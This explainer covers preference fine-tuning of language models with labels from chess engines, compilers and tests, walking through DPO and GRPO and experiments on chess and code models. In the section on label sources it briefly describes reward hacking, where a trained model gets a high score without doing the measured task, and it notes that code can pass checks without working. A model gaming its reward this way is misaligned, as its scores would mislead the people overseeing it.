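# Preference pairs labelled by chess engines, compilers and other programs for fine-tuning language models

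## Preference pairs, DPO and labels that come from programs

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. By then the model can already continue a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and sampling one token after another. Preference fine-tuning adjusts those probabilities using preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two outputs, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The marks usually record a person's judgement, or the prediction of a model trained on people's judgements, but for some tasks a program can supply them. A chess engine can rank two moves, and a compiler or a proof assistant can pass one output and fail another. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of training on such pairs, works the same way whatever the source of the marks, so a program can replace the person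 without any change to the training.

### How people label pairs

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the usual reference point for human labelling. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, covering about 33,000 prompts in all. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine outputs give 36 comparisons. Contractors with the same instructions and training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

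Learning from comparisons is older than language models. In the late 1980s Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, taught a small neural network backgammon by showing it two board positions at a time, with a target of 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. He argued that experts do not think in absolute scores, so it is more natural to record their skill as the moves they chose from those available. The labels came from Tesauro's own moves in 400 games in which he played both sides. On the largest class of test positions, the network matched his choice 65% of the time. An earlier network that scored moves individually matched it 58% of the time, and had 8,000 connection weights compared with about 300 in the new one. His later program TD-Gammon, described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, learned from the differences between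 its own successive predictions instead of from an expert's choices.

Tesauro's network had two mirrored halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number. This prevented circular comparisons, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The statistical model behind DPO has the same structure, with a single number for each response.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

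The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a hidden score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, $r$ is the score or "reward", $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%.

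Before DPO, the standard way to use this model had two stages. Researchers first fitted a reward model, a neural network that predicts human preferences, by choosing its weights so that the observed choices became as probable as possible. They then used reinforcement learning to find a language model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

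The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best possible solution of the objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

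In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards outputs with a high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over every possible output. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the troublesome last term is the same for both outputs to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. With the model in training put in place of the ideal one, the DPO loss follows:

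$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen output is $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected one is $y_l$ ("losing"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\Delta(y)$ is its log-probability for an output $y$ minus the reference model's. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. A larger value of the positive number $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to that copy, because a smaller shift in probability is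 then enough to make the loss low. The quantity $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ acts as an implicit reward, and the expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin between the implicit rewards of the two outputs.

Before the first training step, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both outputs, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. As an invented example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen output by 2 and lowers that of the rejected output by 8. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

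A single training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down. The push is weighted by how badly the model ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once the margin reaches 1, and close to 1 for a pair that the model ranks firmly the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate. The loss constrains only the margin, so the log-probabilities of both outputs can fall. A fall of 2 for the chosen output and 12 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.31. This drop in the chosen output's probability is called likelihood displacement.

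The weight does not depend on how much better the chosen output was. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a narrow preference and an overwhelming one enter DPO's loss in the same form. DPO also compares entire outputs, so it penalizes a whole long chain of reasoning for one mistake, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. However, DPO uses less memory than the older pipeline because it keeps two models in memory instead of four.

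### Four sources of labels

People are the original source of preference labels, but their time is expensive. The oldest way to need less of it is a reward model, which learns from a set of human choices and can then score any number of new outputs. Its scores can also be wrong in ways that training exploits. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the trained model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

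A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that rates or compares outputs. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO now get their labels this way, although models such as GPT-4 are known to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled the separate functions of model-written code twice, once by running unit tests (small checks with a known right result) and once by asking a language model. The judge agreed moderately with the tests but reported too many failures, and training on its labels gave worse results. A language model had also written the tests, though the researchers kept only those that a reference solution passed. They trained with a relative of DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad, so the result is evidence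 about the quality of the labels more than about DPO.

An automatic labeller is a program that ranks or scores outputs without a human judge or a model trained on human choices. Its major limitation is that it works for only some tasks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes reinforcement learning in which a rule checks the final answers to mathematics problems, and a compiler and test cases check solutions to programming problems. A trained reward model scores creative writing and responses to other questions that have no definite answer.

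The term "rule-based" can be misleading. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, uses "rule-based rewards" for scores that come from checking an output against fixed criteria, and notes that others call them "verifiable rewards". But the "rule-based reward models" of GPT-4, described in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), are classifiers built on GPT-4 itself, so they belong with the language-model judges. A program's labels can also reach the language model indirectly. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the developers trained a scoring network on labels from a rule that checks whether answers are correct, then used the network's scores to train the language model.

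### From candidates to pairs

The common procedure with an automatic labeller is to sample several outputs for a prompt, score each with the program, pick one good and one bad, and train on the pair with DPO. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed it closely in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*. They collected programming problems and unit tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, had the model write eight programs for each problem, and ran them all. For each problem, they randomly picked one program that passed and one that failed, which gave them about 3,000 pairs. A problem on which all eight programs pass or all eight fail yields no pair, so the training data lean towards problems that the model solves some of the time.

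The procedure needs a way to check answers, but no reference answers. *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024) emphasizes this advantage because example programs are scarce in Structured Text, a language for industrial controllers. Its labels came from a compiler and a language model. *DSTC* (2024) starts without tests, so the model writes both programs and tests, and every program runs against every test. The program that passes the most tests becomes the chosen one, and the program least likely to be correct becomes the rejected one. Execution still decides the label, but wrong tests can now affect it, so its quality is limited by how well the model understands the problem.

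In the simplest version, all the sampling happens once, before training. In online training, the model generates new candidates as it learns, but the labelling step stays the same.

### Estimates and verdicts

Automatic labellers differ in what they return, and a chess engine returns a graded estimate. Stockfish belongs to the classical family of engines, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes as built on minimax search. It searches through sequences of moves and replies, evaluates the position at the end of each, and works backwards from those values, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip sequences that cannot change the result. Stockfish gives values in centipawns, nominally hundredths of a pawn, so +50 means an advantage worth half a pawn. Every legal move gets a value, so the engine can rank almost any two.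 *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) mentions a project that trained a chess-playing network on billions of Stockfish's move values, using supervised learning rather than preference pairs.

Compilers, test suites and proof assistants are checkers. They report whether an output passes a defined check, but not which of two passing outputs is better. Some researchers have expanded pass or fail into a short scale. Miao and colleagues quote a rule from earlier work in reinforcement learning that awards +1 to a program that passes all its tests, −0.3 to one that fails any test, −0.6 to one that crashes while running and −1 to one that does not compile. They object that a program with one syntax error scores the same −1 as a program full of them. They argue that DPO avoids this problem because it needs only the order of two outputs and can learn finer distinctions from many pairs.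 As illustration, they show two coding problems, each with two wrong programs that got equal scores under the rule but different implicit rewards from the trained model. This is weak evidence because two different texts will nearly always get different implicit rewards. A difference alone does not show that the model has learned which program is less wrong.

Labels from engine estimates and labels from checkers go wrong in different ways. An engine's estimate can be wrong because the search stops somewhere and the value at that point is a guess. Whoever builds the pairs must also decide how many centipawns of difference are enough to call one move better. A checker is rarely wrong about what it checks, but an output can pass the check without doing the task well. A program can compile and do nothing useful, and a test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. The *DeepSeek-V3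 Technical Report* calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", which can hold only as far as the rule captures what the task requires.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Some of the evidence on automatic labels comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs by raising their probability and uses no rejected outputs. The examples may be demonstrations by people, as in the first stage of InstructGPT, or the model's own outputs that passed a check. The second method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues compared it with DPO by training three models on the chosen programs alone and then on the full pairs. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, their strongest model solved 82.9% before training, 79.3% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 87.8% after DPO. Across all three models, fine-tuning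 on the chosen programs lowered nine of twelve scores and DPO raised all twelve, although the paper says that both methods help. The rejected programs seem to account for much of DPO's benefit, but its gain on HumanEval amounts to eight problems.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt the current model writes a group of outputs (64 in that work), and a labeller gives each one a reward $r_i$. The method then computes an advantage,

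$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

and makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, with limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If two of eight programs pass their tests and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each passing program has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with its peers from the same prompt, and the reward can come from a reward model or from a single check. GRPO thus shares the comparative character of DPO but uses the whole group, and with a reward that takes more than two values it also registers how far apart the outputs are. A group in which every output earns the same reward teaches it nothing, just as such a group gives DPO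 no pair.

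## Chess engines as labellers: building the pairs and what models have learned

A chess engine can supply preference pairs for almost any position, given some computing time. Building good pairs still takes judgement, because the difference between two engine values can be important or negligible. There is also little direct evidence about such pairs, because published work has mostly used engine values for supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and the labels in the DPO experiment described below come from another source.

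### From a position to a pair

The prompt is a chess position, usually in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists the pieces row by row and gives whose turn it is. The engine searches from that position and gives each legal move a value in centipawns. Every value must be from the viewpoint of the player about to move. If the builder plays a move before running the engine, the value is from the opponent's viewpoint, so the builder must reverse its sign.

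The next step is to convert centipawns into a chance of winning. Lichess, a free chess site that analyses its users' games with Stockfish, explains why: a loss of 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position, but makes almost no difference in a game that is already won or lost. Its published formula, written more compactly, is

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

where $c$ is the value in centipawns. This is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model again, put to a different use. Here it turns the value of a single position into a chance of winning the game. A player who drops from 0 to −300 falls from 50% to 24.9%, whereas a player who drops from +1000 to +700 falls only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

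As an invented example, suppose the engine gives three moves in one position these values:

| Move | Engine value (centipawns) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | +80 | 57.3% |
| B | +65 | 56.0% |
| C | −250 | 28.5% |

The builder now needs a minimum gap for keeping a pair, say 10 percentage points. A beats C by 28.8 points and B beats C by 27.5, so both pairs stay. A beats B by only 1.4 points, so the builder drops that pair. The remaining pairs teach the model to avoid C but leave open whether to play A or B, which is reasonable when the engine rates them almost equally. Without a threshold, A over B would count as a preference like any other, since DPO uses only which move is better, not by how much.

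The right threshold also depends on the conversion curve. Lichess fitted its formula to games between players rated around 2300, well above average, and it gives a one-pawn advantage a 59% winning chance. A Lichess forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, cites Stockfish's documentation for a steeper curve, on which the same advantage wins half of all games and draws nearly all the others. Counting a draw as half a win, the expected score is almost 75%. A forum post is a weak source for the exact figures, but it illustrates that a ten-point gap on one curve may not be ten points on another.

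### Search depth, near-equal moves and forced mates

Engines measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a single move by one side. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran Stockfish to depth 24 for *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used depth 20 in *ChessArena* and computed the best moves before training, because running the engine during training would have taken too much processor time. Depth 20 is enough for most tactical positions; on 1,008 Lichess puzzles, Stockfish at that depth reproduced the complete published solution 98.4% of the time.

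Quiet positions have no published solution to compare with, and engines often score several moves in them nearly equally. A gap of 15 centipawns can reverse when the engine searches a few plies deeper, so the label on such a pair may be little better than chance. Requiring a minimum gap removes many of these pairs. Researchers can also avoid the problem by training on puzzles, in which one move is much better than the rest. Lichess's puzzle generator uses winning chances to check that a puzzle does not have several winning solutions. But puzzles are full of captures and checkmates, so a model trained only on them is trained on few of the positions that make up most of a game.

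Forced mates need a separate rule because the engine reports them as a number of moves to checkmate, not as a centipawn value that the formula can convert. The simplest rule is to set the chance of winning to 100% for the side that gives mate and 0% for the other side. A mate in two and a mate in six then both get 100%, so they form no pair. A builder who wants the model to finish games quickly also has to rank mates by length.

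Some positions also have several equally fast mates. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026; not the Tang who led *Master Distillation*) accepted any move that turned a mate in N into a mate in N−1, even if it was not the published solution. Accepting only the published move would mark an equally fast mate as wrong, and in a preference pair it would make a perfect move the rejected output.

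### Bare moves and written reasoning

An output can be a bare move such as Nf3 (knight to the square f3) or a page of reasoning that ends in a move. The engine evaluates only the move, even when it is just the last few characters of the output, while DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. If the reasoning takes 200 tokens and the move takes three, most of the training can act on text that the engine hasn't checked.

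A model can reach a correct move through false reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an answer in which a small model finds a checkmate on g7 after stating that the black king is in the centre of the board, when it is in the corner. An engine would mark this answer as chosen, and DPO would then make the false statement more probable along with the move. Conversely, an engine would mark a sound analysis as rejected if it had one mistake at the end.

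Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own training data, which they filtered only by the final move. Tang raises it about models meant to explain chess to people, because when the move is right, a reader who trusts a fluent explanation can be misled by a false step in it.

### Reinforcement learning with a critic trained on Stockfish values

Hwang and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn chess from rewards on answers of this kind. They trained three general models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with GRPO rather than DPO. They split Lichess puzzles into single positions, each with its correct move, to get 19,200 training samples. The prompt contained the position in FEN and a list of the legal moves. Training went through the samples once, in 150 steps, and the model wrote eight answers for each position, for a total of about 154,000 scored answers.

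They compared two rewards. The exact-match reward was 1 if the model's move was the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The second reward came from a critic, a neural network that predicts the chance of winning after a given move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the critic for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) and trained it on 15 billion moves with values from Stockfish. It solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles without search. A critic of this kind approximates the engine's evaluations quickly, but with some errors.

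GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards. If a model guesses at random among 30 legal moves, at least one of eight guesses will be correct about 24% of the time. Under the exact-match reward, the other 76% of groups would provide no signal, apart from the small bonuses for correct format and language. The critic gives different moves different values, so nearly every group is useful. Similarly, eight wrong moves yield no preference pair under an exact-match check, but an engine can still rank them from least bad to worst.

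The critic's reward generally worked better than the reward for exact matches, from which two of the three models learned nothing. It also worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the correct moves. But every model levelled off at around 25–30% on a test of 10,000 new puzzles, where a solution counted only if the entire sequence of moves matched. For comparison, Hwang and colleagues cite a score of 66.5% for models with an Elo rating of 1800. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points between them.

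They also tried using the move's rank among all the legal moves as the reward, in place of the critic's probability. The models learned at different speeds with the two rewards but ended at similar levels. That is mildly encouraging for DPO, which uses only the order of two outputs. Liu and colleagues, however, got poor results from a rank-based reward. Their model chose one of Stockfish's three best moves only 12.7% of the time, compared with 14.8% for random play. They suspect that learning the order of all the moves distracts a model from finding the few best ones. This run is hard to compare with their main one, because it used 10,000 positions rather than 56,000. Training also collapsed quickly when the only reward was for choosing one of Stockfish's top three moves.

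### Two tests of chess knowledge

Hwang and colleagues first suspected that the plateau came from poor reasoning. They fine-tuned two of the models on about 1,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models wrote much fuller analyses, but their puzzle scores reached a similar plateau, and Llama's fell.

They then tested what the models knew about chess before the reinforcement learning. In the first test, the model received a position and one to five moves, and had to write the resulting position in FEN. All six versions (each model with and without instruction tuning) scored 0.0%.

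The second test used MATE, a dataset whose items each contain a position and two candidate moves, one better than the other, so each item already has the form of a preference pair. The models had to pick the better move, and their scores ranged from 12.7% to 53.7%. The models with instruction training scored between 52.0% and 53.7%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The much lower scores among the other models probably include many answers in the wrong format. However, Hwang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on MATE's expert explanations lifted Llama models above GPT-4 and Claude at this task. Liu and colleagues add that choosing between two given moves is far easier than playing.

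The zeros on the first test may exaggerate the models' weakness, because an answer has to reproduce a whole line of notation and a model that misplaces one piece scores the same as one that understands nothing. Still, the two tests together clearly show that these models knew little chess. Hwang and colleagues concluded that pre-training had given the models too little chess knowledge to build on, and that reinforcement learning alone might not make up for it.

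The prompt may also have given the models hints, because it listed the legal moves in standard algebraic notation, which marks a check with + and a checkmate with #. A model could therefore solve a mate in one by copying the move with the # sign. When Hwang and colleagues switched to a notation that gives only the starting and finishing squares, performance dropped substantially. They think the models had seen less of this notation in pre-training, but the loss of the + and # signs could also explain the drop. Without any list of legal moves, the models learned nothing useful.

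### Was missing knowledge the cause of the plateau?

The best support for this explanation comes from C1, which Tang and colleagues built from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that solved almost no puzzles. For each of about 39,000 training puzzles, Stockfish supplied the best line of play, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a short explanation that reached the correct move as if Gemini had not been given the answer. After supervised fine-tuning on these explanations, the model found the right first move in 40.9% of 900 test puzzles. Reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO and an exact-match reward raised this to 48.1%. The same kind of reward had failed for two of the earlier models, but it worked once a model had learned some chess.

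C1's results may also explain why o3's explanations had not helped. C1's accuracy was about 20% with 8,000 explanations, 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000. At that rate, 1,000 explanations would hardly show an effect. The scores are not comparable with the plateau of 25–30%, because C1 had to find only the first move of each solution. Reinforcement learning also did not help with the hardest puzzles, where C1's accuracy went from 26% to 22%, although the difference is only four puzzles in a hundred.

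When a move with the right starting or finishing square earned a reward of 0.5, C1 ended at 39.3%, below its starting score. This is consistent with the success of the critic's reward. A move can share a square with the best move and still lose the game, so the partial credit measured similarity of notation rather than quality of play.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way. They fine-tuned it first on about 12,000 texts about chess and then on about 22,000 answers, nearly all of which ended in one of Stockfish's three best moves. Finally, they used GRPO, with a reward of 0.6 for a top-three move, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.1 for the correct format. When choosing from a list of legal moves, the original model picked a top-three move in 13.4% of test positions, about as often as a random player. Fine-tuning raised this to 23.4%, and GRPO raised it to 40.2%. Without the general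 texts about chess, the model could not produce valid answers for reinforcement learning to use.

This supports the view that some prior knowledge is necessary. Hwang and colleagues also favour the stronger idea that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model can already do. That is harder to reconcile with this result, because GRPO added more on this measure than the fine-tuning did. But the gain was narrow. Without the list of legal moves, the trained model chose a top-three move only 20.2% of the time, and it solved just 10.5% of complete puzzles.

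Too little training is a simpler explanation for the plateau, and the critic network of Ruoss and colleagues supports it. The critic is a transformer, the same general type of network as a language model, but it learned from chess positions and Stockfish's values with no prior training on text. In matches that Badanin (2026) ran for *CHSM8*, versions with 9 to 270 million parameters played at roughly 2400 to 2600 Elo. Engine labels can therefore supply chess knowledge as well as refine it. The critic needed about 100,000 times as many labelled moves as there were scored answers in the GRPO experiment. Its training was also supervised, so each move came with its value and the network did not have to find good moves by trial and error.

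KinGPT, a much smaller model that can only name moves, supports a similar point. Tang also used supervised learning and trained the 25-million-parameter network only on positions and their best moves, with 13.4 million examples. It found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles from 20 themes. C1's reported score on the same themes was 53.6%, but on a different sample of puzzles because C1's were not public.

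The comparison shows that a good puzzle score requires neither knowledge of language nor the ability to explain chess, so the score alone cannot show that a model has either. Tang takes the comparison as evidence that chess-trained language models succeed largely by matching patterns, but it does not quite establish that, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

Another version of KinGPT was trained on positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker settings of itself. It found the best move in only 2.2% of positions from checkmate puzzles and produced a legal move in 28.3%. Tang emphasizes the difference in the kind of position. But this version also had about 244 times fewer positions and one twentieth of the training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the kind of position from the effect of less data and training.

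Full games are a useful check on puzzle results. Badanin had C1 play 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to 2000 Elo. C1 drew 12 and lost the rest, which corresponds to about 1110 Elo. Training had improved C1's ability to find one decisive move in a position known to contain one, which is the skill the labels rewarded, but this was not enough to play full games well.

Lack of knowledge is thus a good explanation for why the three models learned so slowly, but it hasn't been shown to limit what reinforcement learning can teach. A better test would train the same models on the same reward for much longer and compare them with copies first trained on a large body of chess text.

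### How well general language models play

Liu and colleagues had 13 language models play more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and plays at about the level of an average human on Lichess. The best model, o3, was rated 1948 on the study's own scale, compared with 2220 for Maia-1100. Some models ranked below a player that moved at random, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to give a legal move. o3 solved 55.6% of complete puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.0% and Maia-1100 74.6%.

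Larger models identified the pieces on the board far more accurately than the small ones. When asked which piece stood on a given square, Qwen3-8B was right in 36.0% of cases, o3 in 98.5% and DeepSeek-R1 in all of them. The larger models' difficulty was in choosing good moves.

Later models improved on this. On the first-move test for C1, Tang and colleagues measured 76.7% for GPT-5 and 75.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 48.1% for C1. Other general models scored much lower, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25.6%. GPT-5 used about 12,000 tokens per puzzle, while C1 used 178. All these models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what the newest ones can do.

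A language model can also be connected to a network that reads chess positions. Badanin tested one such system, Queen, which explains its moves in words. Queen reached about 2350 Elo over 200 games but took 35 seconds per move, and 6% to 11% of its answers were missing or illegal and had to be generated again.

An engine can also guide a model during play, without changing the model's weights. Tang tried this with RedPajama-3B, a general model that found the best move in 1.2% of positions from checkmate puzzles. An engine rejected bad moves and returned a list of alternatives, for up to ten attempts. Accuracy rose to 21.2%, compared with 2.0% for ten attempts without feedback. Much of that gain may come from the engine. A random player that failed on its first attempt and then made nine different choices from a list of 30 legal moves would find a single best move about 30% of the time.

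### DPO with style descriptions instead of engine values

CHSM8 is a chess model that was trained with DPO. Badanin designed it to play in a style that the user describes in ordinary language, for example by asking it to trade queens early. The model has 210 million parameters and learned chess by imitating 1.07 billion human games. A program then measured features of the board, and language models used them to describe how the players had played. Supervised fine-tuning taught CHSM8 to predict a player's moves using these descriptions.

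Its preference pairs keep the response fixed and vary the prompt, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Both sides contain the same moves, taken from a game played by people. The chosen side combines them with the description of that game, and the rejected side with a description of another game. The label records only which description belongs to the game, and no engine or person judges whether the moves are good.

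In the derivation of DPO, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because the two outputs have the same prompt. With two different descriptions there are two such terms, which generally do not cancel, so the loss has the same form as DPO's without part of its original justification.

Training can also widen the margin in an unintended way, by making the moves very unlikely under any wrong description without making them more likely under the right one. This happened in early runs, where the model became worse at predicting moves from the correct description and its strength fell by 50 to 145 Elo. Badanin therefore added a strong term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting the real moves from the right description, and another that keeps it close to the reference model.

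The main version trained for 20 minutes on about 560,000 games. Badanin compared it with the model before DPO over 2,000 games for each prompt:

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Games with queens traded within 20 moves, when the prompt asks for it | 53.0% | 66.5% |
| Share of moves made with pawns, when the prompt asks for pawn advances | 29.0% | 31.9% |
| Share of castling on the queen's side, when the prompt asks for it | 97.3% | 99.7% |
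| Elo without a style prompt | 1792 | 1797 |
| Change in Elo when the prompt asks for attack at all costs | −40 | −150 |

After DPO, the model followed style requests more closely, and its ordinary strength did not measurably change, since the difference of 5 Elo is well within the margin of error. The heavy loss under the attacking prompt may have come from the model sacrificing pieces as asked. Badanin leans towards this explanation but concedes that one cannot tell from the figure whether the model was playing faithful attacking chess or just playing badly.

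The main version was also the best of about 70 short runs, so luck probably accounts for part of its lead. A repeat with a new random seed traded queens early in 64.8% of games, still far above the starting point. Training longer, for a full pass through 27 million games, made the model better at telling the right description from a wrong one, but it traded queens early in only 58.7% of games.

Most of the change came from the rejected side, where the real moves became much less probable under a wrong description. They also became slightly less probable under the right description, a mild case of likelihood displacement despite the terms meant to prevent it.

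CHSM8 is good evidence that DPO can change which moves a chess model prefers without making the model weaker overall. It does not test whether engine-labelled pairs would make a model stronger, because none of its labels were about how strong a move was.

### Engine labels in other games

Engine values in chess have mostly served as targets for supervised learning, as in the critic of Ruoss and colleagues, or as rewards, as in the GRPO experiments. The same is true of Xiangqi-R1, a Chinese chess example that Liu and colleagues mention, which combined supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. Programs for other games could label pairs in much the same way. Modern Go engines usually estimate the chance of winning directly, so the builder can apply the threshold without first converting from centipawns.

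Preference pairs suit poker less well than chess. A strong poker player has to vary between actions, such as calling and raising with the same hand, so that opponents cannot predict the choice. In a theoretically optimal strategy, all the actions mixed in this way have the same expected value, so a label marking one of them as better would be noise. If a model learned that preference through DPO, it would become more predictable and easier to beat.

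## Compilers, tests and measured speed as labellers of code

Researchers combine several narrow checks to label code, because no single program ranks code the way a chess engine ranks moves. The checks range from parsing, which covers only grammar, to timing, which compares the speed of programs already known to work. How useful a preference pair is depends on which check produced it.

### Five checks and four programs

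As an invented example, suppose the task is to write a Java function that reports whether a list of numbers contains any number twice, and a model offers four programs:

- Program A has the right idea but uses a variable that it never declares.
- Program B is a single line that always answers "no".
- Program C is correct but slow, because it compares every number with every other.
- Program D is correct and fast. It goes through the list once and keeps a set of the numbers it has seen.

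A parser checks only that a text follows the grammar of the programming language, for example that every bracket closes. All four programs pass, since an undeclared variable is not a grammatical mistake.

In a language such as Java, the compiler also checks that every name exists and that every operation receives the type of data it expects, so it rejects A. The other three can run, but the compiler doesn't check whether their answers are right. Python usually reveals name and type errors only when the faulty line runs, so some researchers add a separate type checker.

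Unit tests reject B if any test list contains a repeated number, but B passes if the tests include no such list. A pass shows only that the program is correct on the tested inputs.

A static security scanner checks code without running it, looking for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a database query built directly from text that a user typed. It finds nothing in any of the four programs here. It would help choose between two programs that pass the same tests when one builds its queries unsafely, because ordinary tests rarely include an attack. A clean scan means only that none of the listed patterns appears, and scanners also flag some safe code.

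Running time separates C from D. On a list of 2,000 different numbers, C makes about two million comparisons and D about 2,000 look-ups. On a list of five, the difference would be too small to distinguish from measurement noise. The result therefore depends on the inputs and the machine. Comparing speed is also meaningful only among correct programs, since B is the fastest of the four but is incorrect.

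| Check | Programs that pass | Pairs (chosen > rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | A, B, C, D | none |
| Compiler | B, C, D | B > A, C > A, D > A |
| Unit tests | C, D | C > A, C > B, D > A, D > B |
| Security scanner | A, B, C, D | none |
| Running time, after the tests | C, D | D > C |

Together the checks rank all four programs and yield six different pairs.

### Labels from a compiler alone

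Relying on a compiler can produce pairs like B > A, which teach the model to prefer a useless program to one that a single extra declaration would repair. Such pairs are common because a short program has fewer places for an error. Suppose each line has a 2% chance of containing a compile error. A three-line program that does nothing useful then compiles 94% of the time, and a serious attempt of 40 lines compiles 45% of the time. If a model writes equal numbers of both, the three-line programs make up about 68% of those that compile and 10% of those that don't. DPO on pairs labelled this way would push the model towards writing the three-line programs.

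One remedy is to add a second labeller that assesses what the program does. *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, the Siemens study of code for industrial controllers, combined a compiler with GPT-3.5. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train Phi-3-medium, a general model with 14 billion parameters, on example programs, many of which GPT-4 had translated from Python. They then ran nine rounds of DPO. In each round, the current model wrote 15 programs per task. Programs that did not compile became rejected outputs, and GPT-3.5 sorted the rest into good and bad. The researchers then paired every good program with every bad one. If none of the 15 compiled, GPT-3.5 judged them all, so a program with a compile error could still become the chosen output.

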